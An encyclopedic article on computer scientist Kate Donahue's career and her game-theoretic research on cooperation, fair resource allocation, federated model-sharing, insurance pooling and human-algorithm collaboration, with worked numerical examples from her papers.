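# Kate Donahue: career and research on fairness, game theory and human-AI collaboration

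## Who is Kate Donahue, and what path led from Cornell to MIT and Illinois?

Kate Donahue is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Her research is mostly theoretical. She builds mathematical models of people who share something, such as data, the cost of insurance or a decision that an algorithm helps them make, and works out who ends up better or worse off. Much of this work is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Donahue earned her doctorate at Cornell University in 2024 under the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, spent two academic years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral fellow with Manish Raghavan, and moved to Illinois in the summer of 2026.

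Donahue graduated from Harvard in 2016 with a degree in mathematics, according to the Illinois computing school's notice *2025 Siebel School of Computing and Data Science new faculty members* (Adams, 2025). The previous year's notice, *Siebel School of Computing and Data Science adds sixteen new faculty members* (Adams, 2024), also mentioned a minor in statistics. Donahue must have started the Cornell doctorate around 2018, since Georgia Tech's notice for a February 2024 talk, *SCS Faculty Candidate Seminar* (2024), lists Donahue as a sixth-year doctoral student.

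### Cooperation in two games at once

*Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, an early paper published in *Nature Communications* in August 2020, introduces the vocabulary of Donahue's later work. She was the first author, and she wrote it with Oliver Hauser, an economist at Exeter, Martin Nowak, who works on mathematics and evolutionary biology at Harvard, and Christian Hilbe of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. They pointed out that the theory of reciprocity had mostly studied pairs who meet repeatedly in a single kind of situation. Real pairs usually have several dealings at once. Colleagues run more than one project together, and governments that negotiate over trade also negotiate over climate and security. So a player might use one dealing as leverage in another.

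The building block is the donation game, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1.

Those numbers are utilities, the value each person gets from an outcome. Welfare is the total or average utility of everyone affected, so total welfare here is 8 with two cooperators, 4 with one and 0 with none. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they meet only once, two self-interested players will therefore both defect, and total welfare will be 0 instead of a possible 8. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In much of her later work,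 Donahue looks for the same gap between what is best for an individual and what is best for the group, with data holders or AI users in place of the two players.

Repeated play can close the gap, because a player can punish a defection in the next round. Donahue and colleagues had players repeatedly play two donation games, the one just described and a less valuable one with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. In the unlinked version, a player's move in each game could depend only on the other player's last move in that game. In the linked version, it could depend on the other player's last move in both games. A strategy is a list of probabilities of cooperating, with four in the unlinked version and eight in the linked one.

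The simulated population had 50 players, who all defected at the start. Players occasionally tried a random new strategy or considered copying another player's, and they were more likely to copy a player with a higher payoff. Linking the games raised the cooperation rate from 74.1% to 87.2% in the more valuable game and from 37.5% to 64.4% in the less valuable one, although one might have expected a gain in the second to come with some loss in the first.

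For full cooperation to last, players must not forgive so often that defecting becomes profitable. In unlinked games, the probability of cooperating after a defection can be at most 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two thirds for the less valuable game. A defector there saves the cost of 1 but loses 3 × 1/3 = 1, because the other player withholds cooperation one time in three. In linked games, the limit applies only to a weighted average across the two games. A player can therefore forgive every defection in the less valuable game if they respond by withholding cooperation one time in five in the more valuable one, where the defector again loses 5 × 1/5 = 1.

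Many more strategies meet this looser condition, so random exploration finds one more often. These strategies are also harder to displace. Displacing a strategy that sustains full cooperation took about 1,000 random challengers in the unlinked version and more than 18,000 in the linked version.

Donahue and colleagues concluded that "people often learn to coordinate" across games. That goes somewhat further than their evidence, which includes no human subjects. They showed that simulated players who remember one round learn to coordinate through a simple process of trial and imitation. Linking doesn't always help. In a coordination game, where cooperation can benefit players even in a single meeting, the players already cooperated a great deal without links, and linking lowered the rate slightly.

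Whether cooperation is good also depends on whose welfare counts. Donahue and colleagues discuss older economic research on whether firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude on prices. For the firms, collusion is a form of cooperation, but the customers who pay for it are not players in the game.

### The doctorate

Donahue (2022) summarized her doctoral research in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Uncertainty in Societal Resource Allocation Models*, giving its key question as how to use societal resources to "do the most good". She used both "resources" and "good" broadly. A resource could be concrete, like doctors, or abstract, like data, and in work then under way she treated human time as one. "Good" could mean helping as many people as possible, but also fairness or privacy. A question this broad has no mathematical answer until someone chooses what to measure, and much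 of her research works out when two reasonable measures lead to different recommendations.

When people or organizations share data or expertise, the usual measure of the result is loss, a number for how wrong a prediction or decision is. If a doctor predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 12 days and the patient stays for 10, the error is 2 days, and the loss is 4 under the common convention of squaring errors. Average loss over many patients can show whether the doctor would predict better with an algorithm's advice, or whether a hospital would do better by building a prediction model with other hospitals.

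Donahue's papers from these years follow the list in the 2022 summary fairly closely. The first, written with Kleinberg, was about dividing scarce resources between places whose needs are uncertain. Three more with Kleinberg, published between 2021 and 2023, were about federated learning, in which several data holders build a shared model by combining model parameters rather than raw data. Donahue calls these situations "model-sharing games".

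During this time, Donahue also interned at Amazon with Krishnaram Kenthapadi and Alexandra Chouldechova, and at Google with Kostas Kollias and Sreenivas Gollapudi. She interned twice at Microsoft Research, once in New York with Solon Barocas, in a group that studies fairness and ethics in AI, and once in New England with Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier, in a group that studies the overlap between economics and computer science.

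Donahue has written papers with all seven. Her 2021 paper with Barocas is about how to split the cost of a shared insurance pool, and her 2022 paper with Chouldechova and Kenthapadi is about when a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. Her 2024 paper with Gollapudi and Kollias is about joint decisions by people and algorithms. Immorlica and Lucier were among her co-authors on another 2024 paper, about two parties who learn from experience while each one's results depend on the other's choices. Her publications also include a 2024 April Fool's paper on the game theory of baby names, written by eight people all named Katherine or a variant.

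Donahue held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation during her doctorate, which is awarded to promising students rather than for particular projects. Her first paper with Kleinberg on scarce resources won the best-paper award in the computer science category at the 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Cornell's computer science department gave her thesis its dissertation award.

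The title "Rising Star in EECS" (electrical engineering and computer science) goes to people selected for a workshop. According to Northwestern Engineering's *PhD Student Payal Mohapatra Selected for EECS Rising Stars Workshop*, the workshop has run yearly since 2012 for graduate students and postdocs of historically marginalised or underrepresented genders who want academic careers. In 2024 it accepted 70 of 370 applicants.

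The thesis, *AI as a Resource: Strategy, Uncertainty, and Societal Welfare*, is dated August 2024. Donahue used the same title for the Georgia Tech talk that February and for another on 27 August, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced in *AI as a resource* (2024). The emphasis had moved since 2022 from doctors, data and human time as resources to AI itself as a new resource for humanity.

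In the abstract for Georgia Tech, Donahue wrote that AI can be a boon to society but can also do harm, "especially with inappropriate use". She proposed studying how people decide whether to build AI models and share them with others, and how they decide to divide tasks between their own expertise and a model's. The abstract discusses the risks of AI only briefly and in general terms, and does not argue for any particular law or policy.

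### MIT and Illinois

The post at MIT was a METEOR fellowship, short for "Mentored Opportunities in Research". According to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *METEOR Postdoctoral Fellowship Program*, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory set up the programme in 2020 to support exceptional researchers and broaden participation in the field. Fellows join a research group and get one year of funding, which MIT may renew for a second. Raghavan hosted Donahue, and the two have since written about what consumers gain or lose when AI models become more or less alike. She also joined MIT's AI for Society working group and helped organise its new seminar.

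Published dates for Donahue's move to Illinois differ. In September 2024, Adams wrote that Donahue would spend the 2024–25 academic year at MIT and start at Illinois in fall 2025. A year later, Adams gave the start as August 2026 and described Donahue as still a METEOR fellow. The later date is correct. Donahue spent a second year at MIT, which the fellowship's terms allow, and was teaching at Illinois by fall 2026. The school had placed her work in three of its research areas: theory, artificial intelligence and interactive computing, which concerns how people use computers. Donahue is also a faculty affiliate of AImpact, a centre at the university, according to its profile page, *Kate Donahue*.

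Donahue spent much of the two years before the move organising meetings. In the summer of 2025 she co-organised three workshops. One, at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, was on collaboration between humans and algorithms. Another, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, was on reliable and responsible foundation models (large AI models that developers adapt to many uses). The third, in Chicago that August, was on incentives for sharing data and learning together.

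A workshop on agency in collaborative learning followed the next spring at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. A workshop in Rome on game theory and large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and another on the Greek island of Lemnos, WALE 2026, took place in the summer of 2026.

Donahue's first seminar at Illinois, for graduate students, ran in fall 2026. She advertised it as "AIs in the wild", but its official title at the Grainger College of Engineering was *AIs in the World*. Its subtitle was "teammates, rivals, and scorecards". The syllabus covered AI tools that work well with a person involved, teams of AI agents, and the design of benchmarks and leaderboards, the tests and public rankings people use to compare AI models.

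One example in the course description is LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. According to the description, a good leaderboard has to help consumers and give the companies that make the models good incentives. This is a game-theoretic view of ranking, because developers will build their models with the list in mind once a position on it is worth money.

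## What did the doctoral research find about sharing resources, data and costs fairly?

In *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) distinguished two goals, using the example of a planner who must place two emergency generators in two villages before knowing where the next storm will hit. Utilization is the expected number of people in need who get help. Fairness, as they define it, means that a person in need has the same chance of getting help wherever they live.

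Each week, village A has a 40% chance that two houses lose power, and village B has a 70% chance that three do. Otherwise, no houses lose power. There are two generators, each of which serves one house and can't be moved after the storm. Putting both in B gives the highest possible utilization, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 houses. But a house in A then never gets a generator, while a house in B that loses power has a 67% chance of getting one. With one generator in each village, utilization falls to 1.1 houses, and the chances become 50% in A and 33% in B.

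A weekly lottery is fairer than giving each village one generator, and it has higher utilization. If the lottery has an 80% chance of putting one generator in each village and a 20% chance of putting both in B, a house in need has a 40% chance of getting a generator in either village, and utilization is 1.16.

Donahue and Kleinberg measured the conflict by the price of fairness, which is the highest possible utilization divided by the highest utilization a fair allocation can achieve. With the lottery, the price of exact equality is 1.4/1.16, or about 1.2. They also considered a looser standard that lets the chances in any two places differ by up to a tolerance α.

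If the planner can hand out only whole units, without lotteries, the price of fairness has no upper limit. With lotteries or divisible resources, it is at most 1/α. The proof starts from the allocation that helps the most people and reduces the share of every place where the chance of help is above α until that chance equals α. No two chances then differ by more than α, and every place still helps at least a fraction α of the people it helped before. This guarantee is weak, because a tolerance of 0.1 could still reduce utilization by 90%, and there is no limit on the loss when the chances must be exactly equal. If one place often has small needs and another has rare but enormous ones, equalizing the chances of help can mean sending most of the resource to the second place, where it usually sits idle.

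The price of fairness is lower for common statistical distributions of need. It is exactly 1, meaning that fairness does not reduce utilization, when need in every place follows the same curve, scaled to the local average. This holds for exponential distributions and for Weibull distributions with the same shape. To maximize utilization, a planner shifts resources until the last unit in each place has the same chance of being used. If the curves differ only in scale, this makes supply proportional to average need, which also gives people in every place the same chance of getting help.

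For power-law distributions, where extreme need is rare but not negligible, the price of fairness never exceeds a constant that depends only on the number of places. For two places, that constant is 3. Donahue and Kleinberg calculated the price for particular power laws and found that it was often around 1.1.

Their fairness standard does not account for past neglect. Their model also assumes that need does not depend on supply, though they acknowledged that sending doctors to a region would probably change the number of people who are ill there.

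### Sharing a model

Unlike sharing generators, sharing data doesn't use them up, but other people's data can mislead. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) imagined hospitals that each want to know how well a procedure works on their own patients. A hospital with few patients gets an unreliable estimate, but it can use federated learning to combine its model's parameters with those of other hospitals. In the simplest version, all of them use one average, weighted by each hospital's number of patients. Including more patients reduces random noise, but the average is biased for a hospital whose patients differ from the others'.

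They worked out exactly how these effects balance when each player estimates an average. Let *μ* be the noise in a single data point and *σ*² the variance between the players' true averages. A player with *n* data points has an expected loss of *μ*/*n* when working alone. In a coalition with *N* data points altogether, its expected loss is

*μ*/*N* + *σ*² × (*S* + *R*²)/*N*²

where *R* is the number of data points the other members hold and *S* is the sum of the squares of their individual holdings. The first term is noise, which shrinks as the coalition grows. The second is bias, which is large when most of the data belong to others.

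In her 2022 research summary, Donahue worked through two pairs of players with *μ* = 10 and *σ*² = 1. When the players have 6 and 20 data points, the smaller player's loss in the coalition is 10/26 + 2 × (20/26)², or 1.57. The table shows both of her examples and a case between them.

| Data points | Smaller player alone | Smaller player in coalition | Larger player alone | Larger player in coalition |
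|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 6 and 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 6 and 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 |

With 6 and 20 data points both players join, and with 6 and 40 both stay apart. A small player doesn't always benefit from a large partner, because the partner's data can outweigh its own. Two players always agree on whether to join, because the formula reduces to the same condition for both. Joining helps if the harmonic mean of their data counts (twice their product divided by their sum) is below *μ*/*σ*², which is 10 here. The harmonic mean is 9.2 for 6 and 20, exactly 10 for 6 and 30, and 10.4 for 6 and 40.

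Suppose two players have 5 data points each and a third has 25. The large player would do slightly better with one small partner than alone, with a loss of 0.39 instead of 0.40, but its loss would rise to 0.41 if it joined both. A small player's loss is 1.72 with the large player and only 1.50 with the other small one, so the small players pair up and leave the large player alone. This is the only stable arrangement, meaning that no player would rather work alone or move to another group that would accept it.

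When all players have the same number of data points, the best arrangement again depends on the ratio *μ*/*σ*². If each player has fewer data points than this ratio, everyone does best in one big coalition, and if each has more, everyone does best alone. For players with one of two amounts of data, Donahue and Kleinberg proved that a stable arrangement always exists, which isn't true of coalition games in general, and gave an efficient method for finding one.

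Much of the conflict arises because every player has to use the same average. If each player can blend the shared model with its own, nobody does worse by joining than by working alone, although a subgroup may still prefer to break away. If each player can choose a separate weight for every other player's contribution, a single coalition of everybody is best for all, because a player can give an unhelpful contribution a weight of zero.

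These are expected losses, averaged over the kinds of players there might be. A hospital doesn't know how unusual its patients are, so one with very atypical patients could join because joining lowers its expected loss, and then do much worse than expected.

### Are stable coalitions efficient and fair?

Players who each minimize their own loss may not minimize the total loss. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) calculated the total by weighting each player's loss by how many data points the player has, and found a simple way to minimize it. The method starts with every player alone, adds players to one coalition in order of size, smallest first, and stops when the next player would do worse by joining.

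The grouping with the lowest total loss isn't always stable. When three players have 1, 8 and 15 data points, the total is lowest if the players with 1 and 8 work together. But the smallest player has a lower loss with the largest one (2.38 instead of 2.69), and the largest player also benefits from working with it. If these two pair up, the total rises from 21.78 to 21.88, an increase of less than half a percent.

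In general, the worst stable arrangement has at most nine times the lowest possible total loss. The proof compares the worst and best losses a player could have. In a stable arrangement, no player does worse than it would alone. A player with more than about half of *μ*/*σ*² data points can at best halve its loss by joining a coalition, so its gap is at most a factor of two. Players with less data can gain more from a good coalition, which is why the general bound is nine. The gap in the three-player example is far below that bound, and in Donahue's two-player examples there is no gap. The weighted total loss is 20 when the players stay apart, 19.23 when those with 6 and 20 data points join, and 20.43 when those with 6 and 40 do, so each pair's own choice also gives the lowest total.

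This total gives a player with 40 data points almost seven times the weight of a player with 6, so the total may be low even when small players do badly. In *Fairness in model-sharing games* (2021), Donahue and Kleinberg therefore compared two standards of fairness. Egalitarian fairness means that players have similar losses, which makes sense if a hospital has little data because it is poor. Under proportional fairness, players who contribute more data have lower losses, which makes sense if two hospitals are equally rich and one has made more effort to collect data. If the proportionality is strict, a player with twice the data has half the loss, the same ratio as if everyone worked alone.

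On the egalitarian standard, they proved that one member's loss can be at most 2*c* + 1 times another's, where *c* is the largest member's data count divided by *μ*/*σ*². The extreme case is a member with very little data who in effect uses a large member's model and bears the full bias. With 6 and 20 data points, *c* is 2 and the limit is 5, while the actual ratio is 3.2. With 6 and 40, the limit is 9 and the ratio is 6.9. Both ratios are within their limits, but a limit of 9 allows a great deal of inequality, and the limit rises with the largest member's data count.

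Under strict proportionality, a player with half as much data as another would have twice the loss. When two players have 6 and 20 data points, the smaller one has 3.2 times the larger one's loss, slightly less than the proportional 3.33. When they have 6 and 40, it has 6.9 times the loss, more than the proportional 6.67. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that a small player's loss never exceeds the proportional level in a coalition where every member does at least as well as it would alone. The pair with 6 and 40 data points exceeds that level, but it would not form because at least one player would do better alone.

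Equality can also be defined in other ways. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines one model as more egalitarian than another if its performance is more uniform across all participants, as measured, for instance, by standard deviation. If inequality is measured as the difference between the two players' losses, sharing reduces it from 1.17 to 1.08 for players with 6 and 20 data points, but increases it from 1.42 to 1.48 for players with 6 and 40. On this measure too, the coalition that increases inequality is the one that both players would refuse.

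### When joining has a cost

Model-sharing games are free to enter, and players care only about their loss. If one player has 6 data points and the other has 20, joining reduces the larger player's loss by just 0.009, so even a tiny fee or privacy risk could keep it out. In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game*, Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2023) use a different model that centres on such costs. Everyone starts with the same expectation of how much data the coalition will have, and joins if the expected gain covers their own cost. They then see how much data it actually has, and decide again.

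Expectations can be self-fulfilling in this model. If everybody expects an empty coalition, nobody joins. There can also be tipping points, below which a coalition shrinks and above which it grows. An organiser who wants a large coalition therefore needs to pay participants only until it passes that point. Donahue and Kleinberg's static model cannot represent this kind of policy.

Hu and colleagues grouped Donahue and Kleinberg's work with studies that assume willing participants. That is only partly fair, because players in model-sharing games can refuse to join and can leave. In their own main worked case, Hu and colleagues simplified by assuming that all participants want to estimate the same average, so the bias that drives Donahue and Kleinberg's results doesn't arise.

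Model-sharing games also assume that players report their data counts honestly. Each player's count is fixed and known to all, and it determines the player's weight in the average, so a hospital that overstated its count could pull the shared model towards its own patients. The exact formulas hold only for averages and for linear regressions with many more data points than variables. Donahue and Kleinberg pointed to evidence that loss often falls along simple curves as data grow, which suggests that similar formulas might apply more widely. Still, these results don't show which coalitions would be stable for a large neural network.

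They also warned that shared parameters can sometimes reveal information about the underlying data. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) let participants protect themselves by adding random noise to their data. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that changing one person's data can change the probability of any published result only slightly. The parameter *ε* limits this change, and a smaller *ε* means more noise and more privacy. In their model, each participant has one data point and is worse off when the shared estimate is less accurate and when *ε* is higher, because privacy is weaker.

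Players who choose their own *ε* add too much noise because each gets the full benefit of their own privacy, while the loss of accuracy falls on everyone. In an example with three identical players, having a planner choose *ε* to minimize their total burden, instead of letting them choose for themselves, reduces that burden from 6.72 to 5.95 and the variance of the estimate from 1.48 to 0.89. But three players who shared nothing would have a total burden of only 3, so they would never form this coalition voluntarily. The example shows only how privacy choices affect a group that already exists.

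For large numbers of players, Bassily and colleagues found that letting people choose both their own privacy level and whether to join is highly inefficient. Most of this inefficiency disappears if a central designer sets one privacy level for everyone and people choose only whether to join. The result is then within a constant factor of the best possible, however many players there are. This holds whether the privacy cost per person rises, falls or stays the same as the coalition grows. The inefficiency therefore comes almost entirely from letting people choose their own privacy levels, rather than from letting them stay out.

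The model assumes that players know one another's privacy costs and actually add the noise they have chosen. Bassily and colleagues suggested cryptographic checks to enforce the second condition. The model also assumes that all the data come from the same distribution, so, like the main case of Hu and colleagues, it leaves out the bias between players.

### Sharing the cost of insurance

The conflict between equality and contribution also arises when people share costs. In insurance, actuarial fairness means charging people according to their risk, and solidarity means charging everyone the same. Writers on insurance usually treat the two as opposites, but Donahue and Barocas (2021) argued in *Better Together* that the contrast is less sharp when larger pools cost less per person.

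They considered 1,000 drivers who each insure a car worth $1,000. Half are like Alice, with a 2% risk of losing the car, and half are like Bob, with a 2.5% risk. Expected claims are therefore $20 for Alice and $25 for Bob. If the insurer collects only enough to cover expected claims and charges everyone $22.50, Bob saves $2.50 because Alice pays $2.50 more.

But an insurer that collects only the expected claims will run short about half the time. Donahue and Barocas therefore added a safety margin of two standard deviations, which cuts the chance of a shortfall to 2.27%. In separate pools, Alice now pays $32.52 and Bob $38.96. In a joint pool, random fluctuations partly cancel out, so the insurer needs a smaller margin. The total it must collect falls from $35,741 to $31,878, or $31.88 per person if everyone pays the same. Bob saves $7.08, and even Alice saves 64 cents.

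Even pricing fails if the risks are too far apart. If Bob's risk is 4%, the even price is $40.77, but Alice would pay only $32.52 in a low-risk pool. Once drivers like Alice leave, Bob pays $57.53, the same as he would without any solidarity. Donahue and Barocas proposed a more flexible rule that charges Alice what she would pay in the low-risk pool and gives Bob all the savings, so he pays about $49. They proved that this is the largest subsidy that doesn't give low-risk drivers a reason to leave. In the original example, where Bob's risk is 2.5%, the same rule would charge him $31.23, which is less than Alice pays.

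When insurance prices are proportional to risk, a driver can benefit from having more dangerous drivers in her pool. For example, Alice pays $28.36 when Bob's risk is 2.5% but only $27.28 when it is 4%. Donahue and Barocas proved that stable prices that exactly cover the total cost must create incentives of this kind. This weakens one argument for actuarial fairness, that it keeps people from bearing the costs of others' risks.

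Another common argument is that higher prices encourage caution. Donahue and Barocas set it aside by assuming that people cannot change their risk, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. They also excluded health insurance, which many societies treat as a right.

Alice's gain from even pricing depends heavily on the size of the pools, because the safety margin per driver shrinks as a pool grows. With 50,000 drivers of each type instead of 500, Alice's price under the same formula is $21.25 in a low-risk pool and $23.44 in an evenly priced joint pool, so even pricing would again cost her more.

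## When does a person using an algorithm decide better than either would alone?

Even when a hospital has a good prediction model, doctors usually make the final decision. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) asked when this arrangement achieves complementarity, meaning that a person using an algorithm has a lower average loss than either the person or the algorithm alone.

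They divided cases into regimes. A regime is a class of cases on which the person has one fixed loss, *h*, and the algorithm another, *a*. Blurred scans might be one regime and sharp scans another, though neither partner needs to know which regime a case belongs to. The person's average loss over all cases is *H*, and the algorithm's is *A*. In each regime, the person puts a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on their own judgement, and the combined loss is

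*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *a*

The weight can differ between regimes. The formula assumes that the combined loss depends only on the two partners' losses in a given regime, and that it always lies between them. The second assumption leaves out errors that cancel, as when a doctor guesses too high, the algorithm guesses too low, and the average is right. So within any one regime, the team can at best match the better partner. It can beat both only on average across regimes, by relying more on the person in some and more on the algorithm in others.

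### One doctor, one algorithm, three results

In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Unaided doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5, so *H* = 0.75 and *A* = 0.5. The patients' records are split evenly between two regimes.

| Scenario and regime | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
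| Scenario 1, regime 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Scenario 1, regime 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Scenario 2, regime 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Scenario 2, regime 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Scenario 3, regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Scenario 3, regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

In scenario 1, doctors put more trust in whichever is worse at a given case, themselves or the algorithm, and the team's average loss is 0.79, higher than either partner's alone. In scenario 2, they put more trust in whichever is better, and the average loss falls to 0.53, which beats unaided doctors but not the algorithm. Scenario 3 keeps the weights of scenario 2 but spreads the errors more unevenly. Its average loss is 0.45, and it is the only scenario in which the team achieves complementarity, meaning that it does better than either partner alone.

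Besides uneven errors, a change in weights can let a person using an algorithm decide better than either would alone. If the doctors in scenario 1 swapped their two weights, their average loss would fall from 0.79 to 0.47, below the algorithm's 0.5.

Donahue and colleagues proved that complementarity is impossible in several situations. One is when each partner's loss is the same in every regime, because switching between them then gains nothing. Another is when the person uses the same weight in every regime, because the team's average loss then lies between *H* and *A*. A third is when one partner is at least as good as the other in every regime, because relying on the weaker partner can never help.

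They also found the exact condition for complementarity. When the algorithm has the lower average loss, it can be written as

(*H* − *A*) × average *w* < Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*)

The covariance on the right measures how far the weight on the person rises in the regimes where the algorithm does relatively badly. The left side is the penalty for giving any weight to the partner who is worse on average. In all three scenarios the average weight is 0.5, so this penalty is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariance is −0.160 in scenario 1 and 0.100 in scenario 2, both too small to offset the penalty, and 0.175 in scenario 3, which is enough.

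The team can do better than either partner alone even when both find the same cases hard. In another example, both have a higher loss in regime 1, as they might if its images were blurred. The doctor's losses are 1.48 and 0.02, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the weights of scenario 3, the team's loss is again 0.45, because the doctor's relative advantage changes as much between the regimes as before.

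### Who gains when the average improves

Complementarity conflicts with a simple idea of fairness, that everyone should gain from the algorithm's introduction. In each regime, the combined loss lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's, so it can be lower than the unaided doctor's in every regime only if the algorithm is better than the doctor in every regime. Complementarity would then be impossible. In scenario 3, loss falls from 1.15 to 0.44 for patients in regime 1 but rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for those in regime 2.

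Donahue and colleagues describe this as at least one group doing worse, but their proof strictly shows only that at least one regime doesn't improve. Results in that regime could stay the same if doctors ignored the algorithm there completely, but giving it any weight would make them worse.

The gap between groups can still shrink. In scenario 3, the difference in loss between the regimes is 0.8 for unaided doctors and 0.6 for the algorithm, but only 0.02 for the team. The team's gap never exceeds the larger of the partners' gaps if one partner is better in the regime where the team does worst and the other is better where the team does best. Without this condition, the team's gap can exceed both partners' gaps. In an example with three regimes, the team achieves complementarity, but its gap is 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the algorithm.

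A gap between regimes may be harmless if they differ by image quality, but if they differ by race or income, a better average could hide a serious harm.

### Choosing from a shortlist

A person may choose from options an algorithm has picked out, instead of blending two predictions. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, modelled an algorithm that ranks *n* options and shows its top *k* to a person, who picks their favourite. For example, a doctor might choose between two suggested diagnoses. The team succeeds if the person picks the best of all *n* options.

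Both partners' rankings follow the true order with random mistakes. In the main version, called the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−*φ* × *d*), where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and *φ* measures accuracy.

When a person and an algorithm are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, and the algorithm shows the person two options, they always do better together than either would alone. With three options and *φ* = 1, each picks the best option 67% of the time alone, compared with 69% together.

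The proof pairs each case in which the person corrects the algorithm's mistake with one in which the person overrides its correct choice. Suppose the algorithm ranks three options 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them 1, 2, 3, where 1 is the best. The algorithm shows 3 and 1, and the person correctly picks 1. Swapping options 1 and 3 in both rankings gives 1, 3, 2 for the algorithm and 3, 2, 1 for the person, who now wrongly picks 3. The first pair of rankings contains two mistakes and the second contains four, so the first is more likely. Donahue and colleagues showed that when the algorithm shows two options, each correction is at least as likely as the error paired with it, and sometimes more likely.

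The person's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm shortlists two of three options and the person chooses between them, and that one of the two would be right 74% of the time alone and the other 67%. Together they are right 74% of the time if the person is the more accurate one, but only 71% if the algorithm is. Once an algorithm is fairly good, the best option is nearly always on its shortlist, so further improvement adds little, while the person's accuracy still affects the final choice directly. A person who is right 67% of the time can therefore do better with an algorithm than either would alone if the algorithm is right between about 59% and 70% of the time.

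These gains depend on the person judging independently. Donahue and colleagues also modelled anchoring, in which seeing the algorithm's order pulls the person's ranking towards it. If the person treats that order as the truth and makes random mistakes around it, they add errors but no information, so the team does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either partner is. In the example with *φ* = 1, success falls to 55%. In simulations with five options, the team still did better than either partner alone when anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short.

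Real people can anchor strongly on an algorithm's suggestions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions, supposedly from an AI.

### Teaching the person or suiting their beliefs

Both models hold the person's skill fixed, but a doctor who uses an algorithm for years may learn from it. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), Noti, Donahue and colleagues studied an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor sees, while the doctor interprets the results. They asked whether it should choose the most informative tests or those the doctor already understands.

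In their example, the true importance of three tests is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes it is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true importance to the expected loss, while showing it adds the square of the doctor's error about that importance. For the first test, these are 0.09 and 0.25, so for a single patient it is better to hide that test, even though it is the most informative. The expected loss is 0.0925 with only the second and third tests, and 0.2525 with all three.

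If the doctor learns a test's true importance after using it once, showing all three tests gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after. If the algorithm keeps hiding the first test, the loss is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. When all patients count equally, showing all three tests gives a lower total loss from the third patient on. When each patient counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it gives a lower total loss in the long run if that fraction is above 0.64.

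Noti and colleagues proved that an optimal algorithm can show the same set of tests every time. In their model, each test contributes separately to the loss, so there is no benefit in delaying a test that is worth teaching. Greater patience or faster learning favours more informative tests. For most of the analysis, they assumed that the algorithm is given the true importance of each test, the doctor's beliefs and how fast the doctor learns. They also acknowledged that choosing information to suit someone's mistaken beliefs can look like manipulation, especially if it leads a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives.

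The result that a fixed set is enough requires test results to be independent of one another. Carnegie Mellon researchers Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) dropped this assumption in a follow-up without Donahue, *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*. They considered doctors who estimate a missing result from related ones. A doctor who never sees oxygen readings may still infer them from an X-ray, and then misjudge what the readings mean. Showing the missing test a few times early on would correct the mistake.

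Guan and colleagues proved that fixed sets can then do arbitrarily badly, and that the best policy varies the tests at first and later settles on one set. Finding that policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Even a weak correlation can matter. In their example, the doctor can see one of two equally important tests at a time, each viewing halves the doctor's squared error, and the discount factor is 0.99. Alternating the tests is better than always showing the same one once the correlation exceeds 0.14.

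### What happens in real teams

The broadest evidence on complementarity is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people using AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. Combining them helped when the person alone was more accurate than the AI (+0.46) and hurt when the AI alone was more accurate (−0.54). The shortlist model shows an asymmetry in the same direction, though the experiments covered many other ways of working together.

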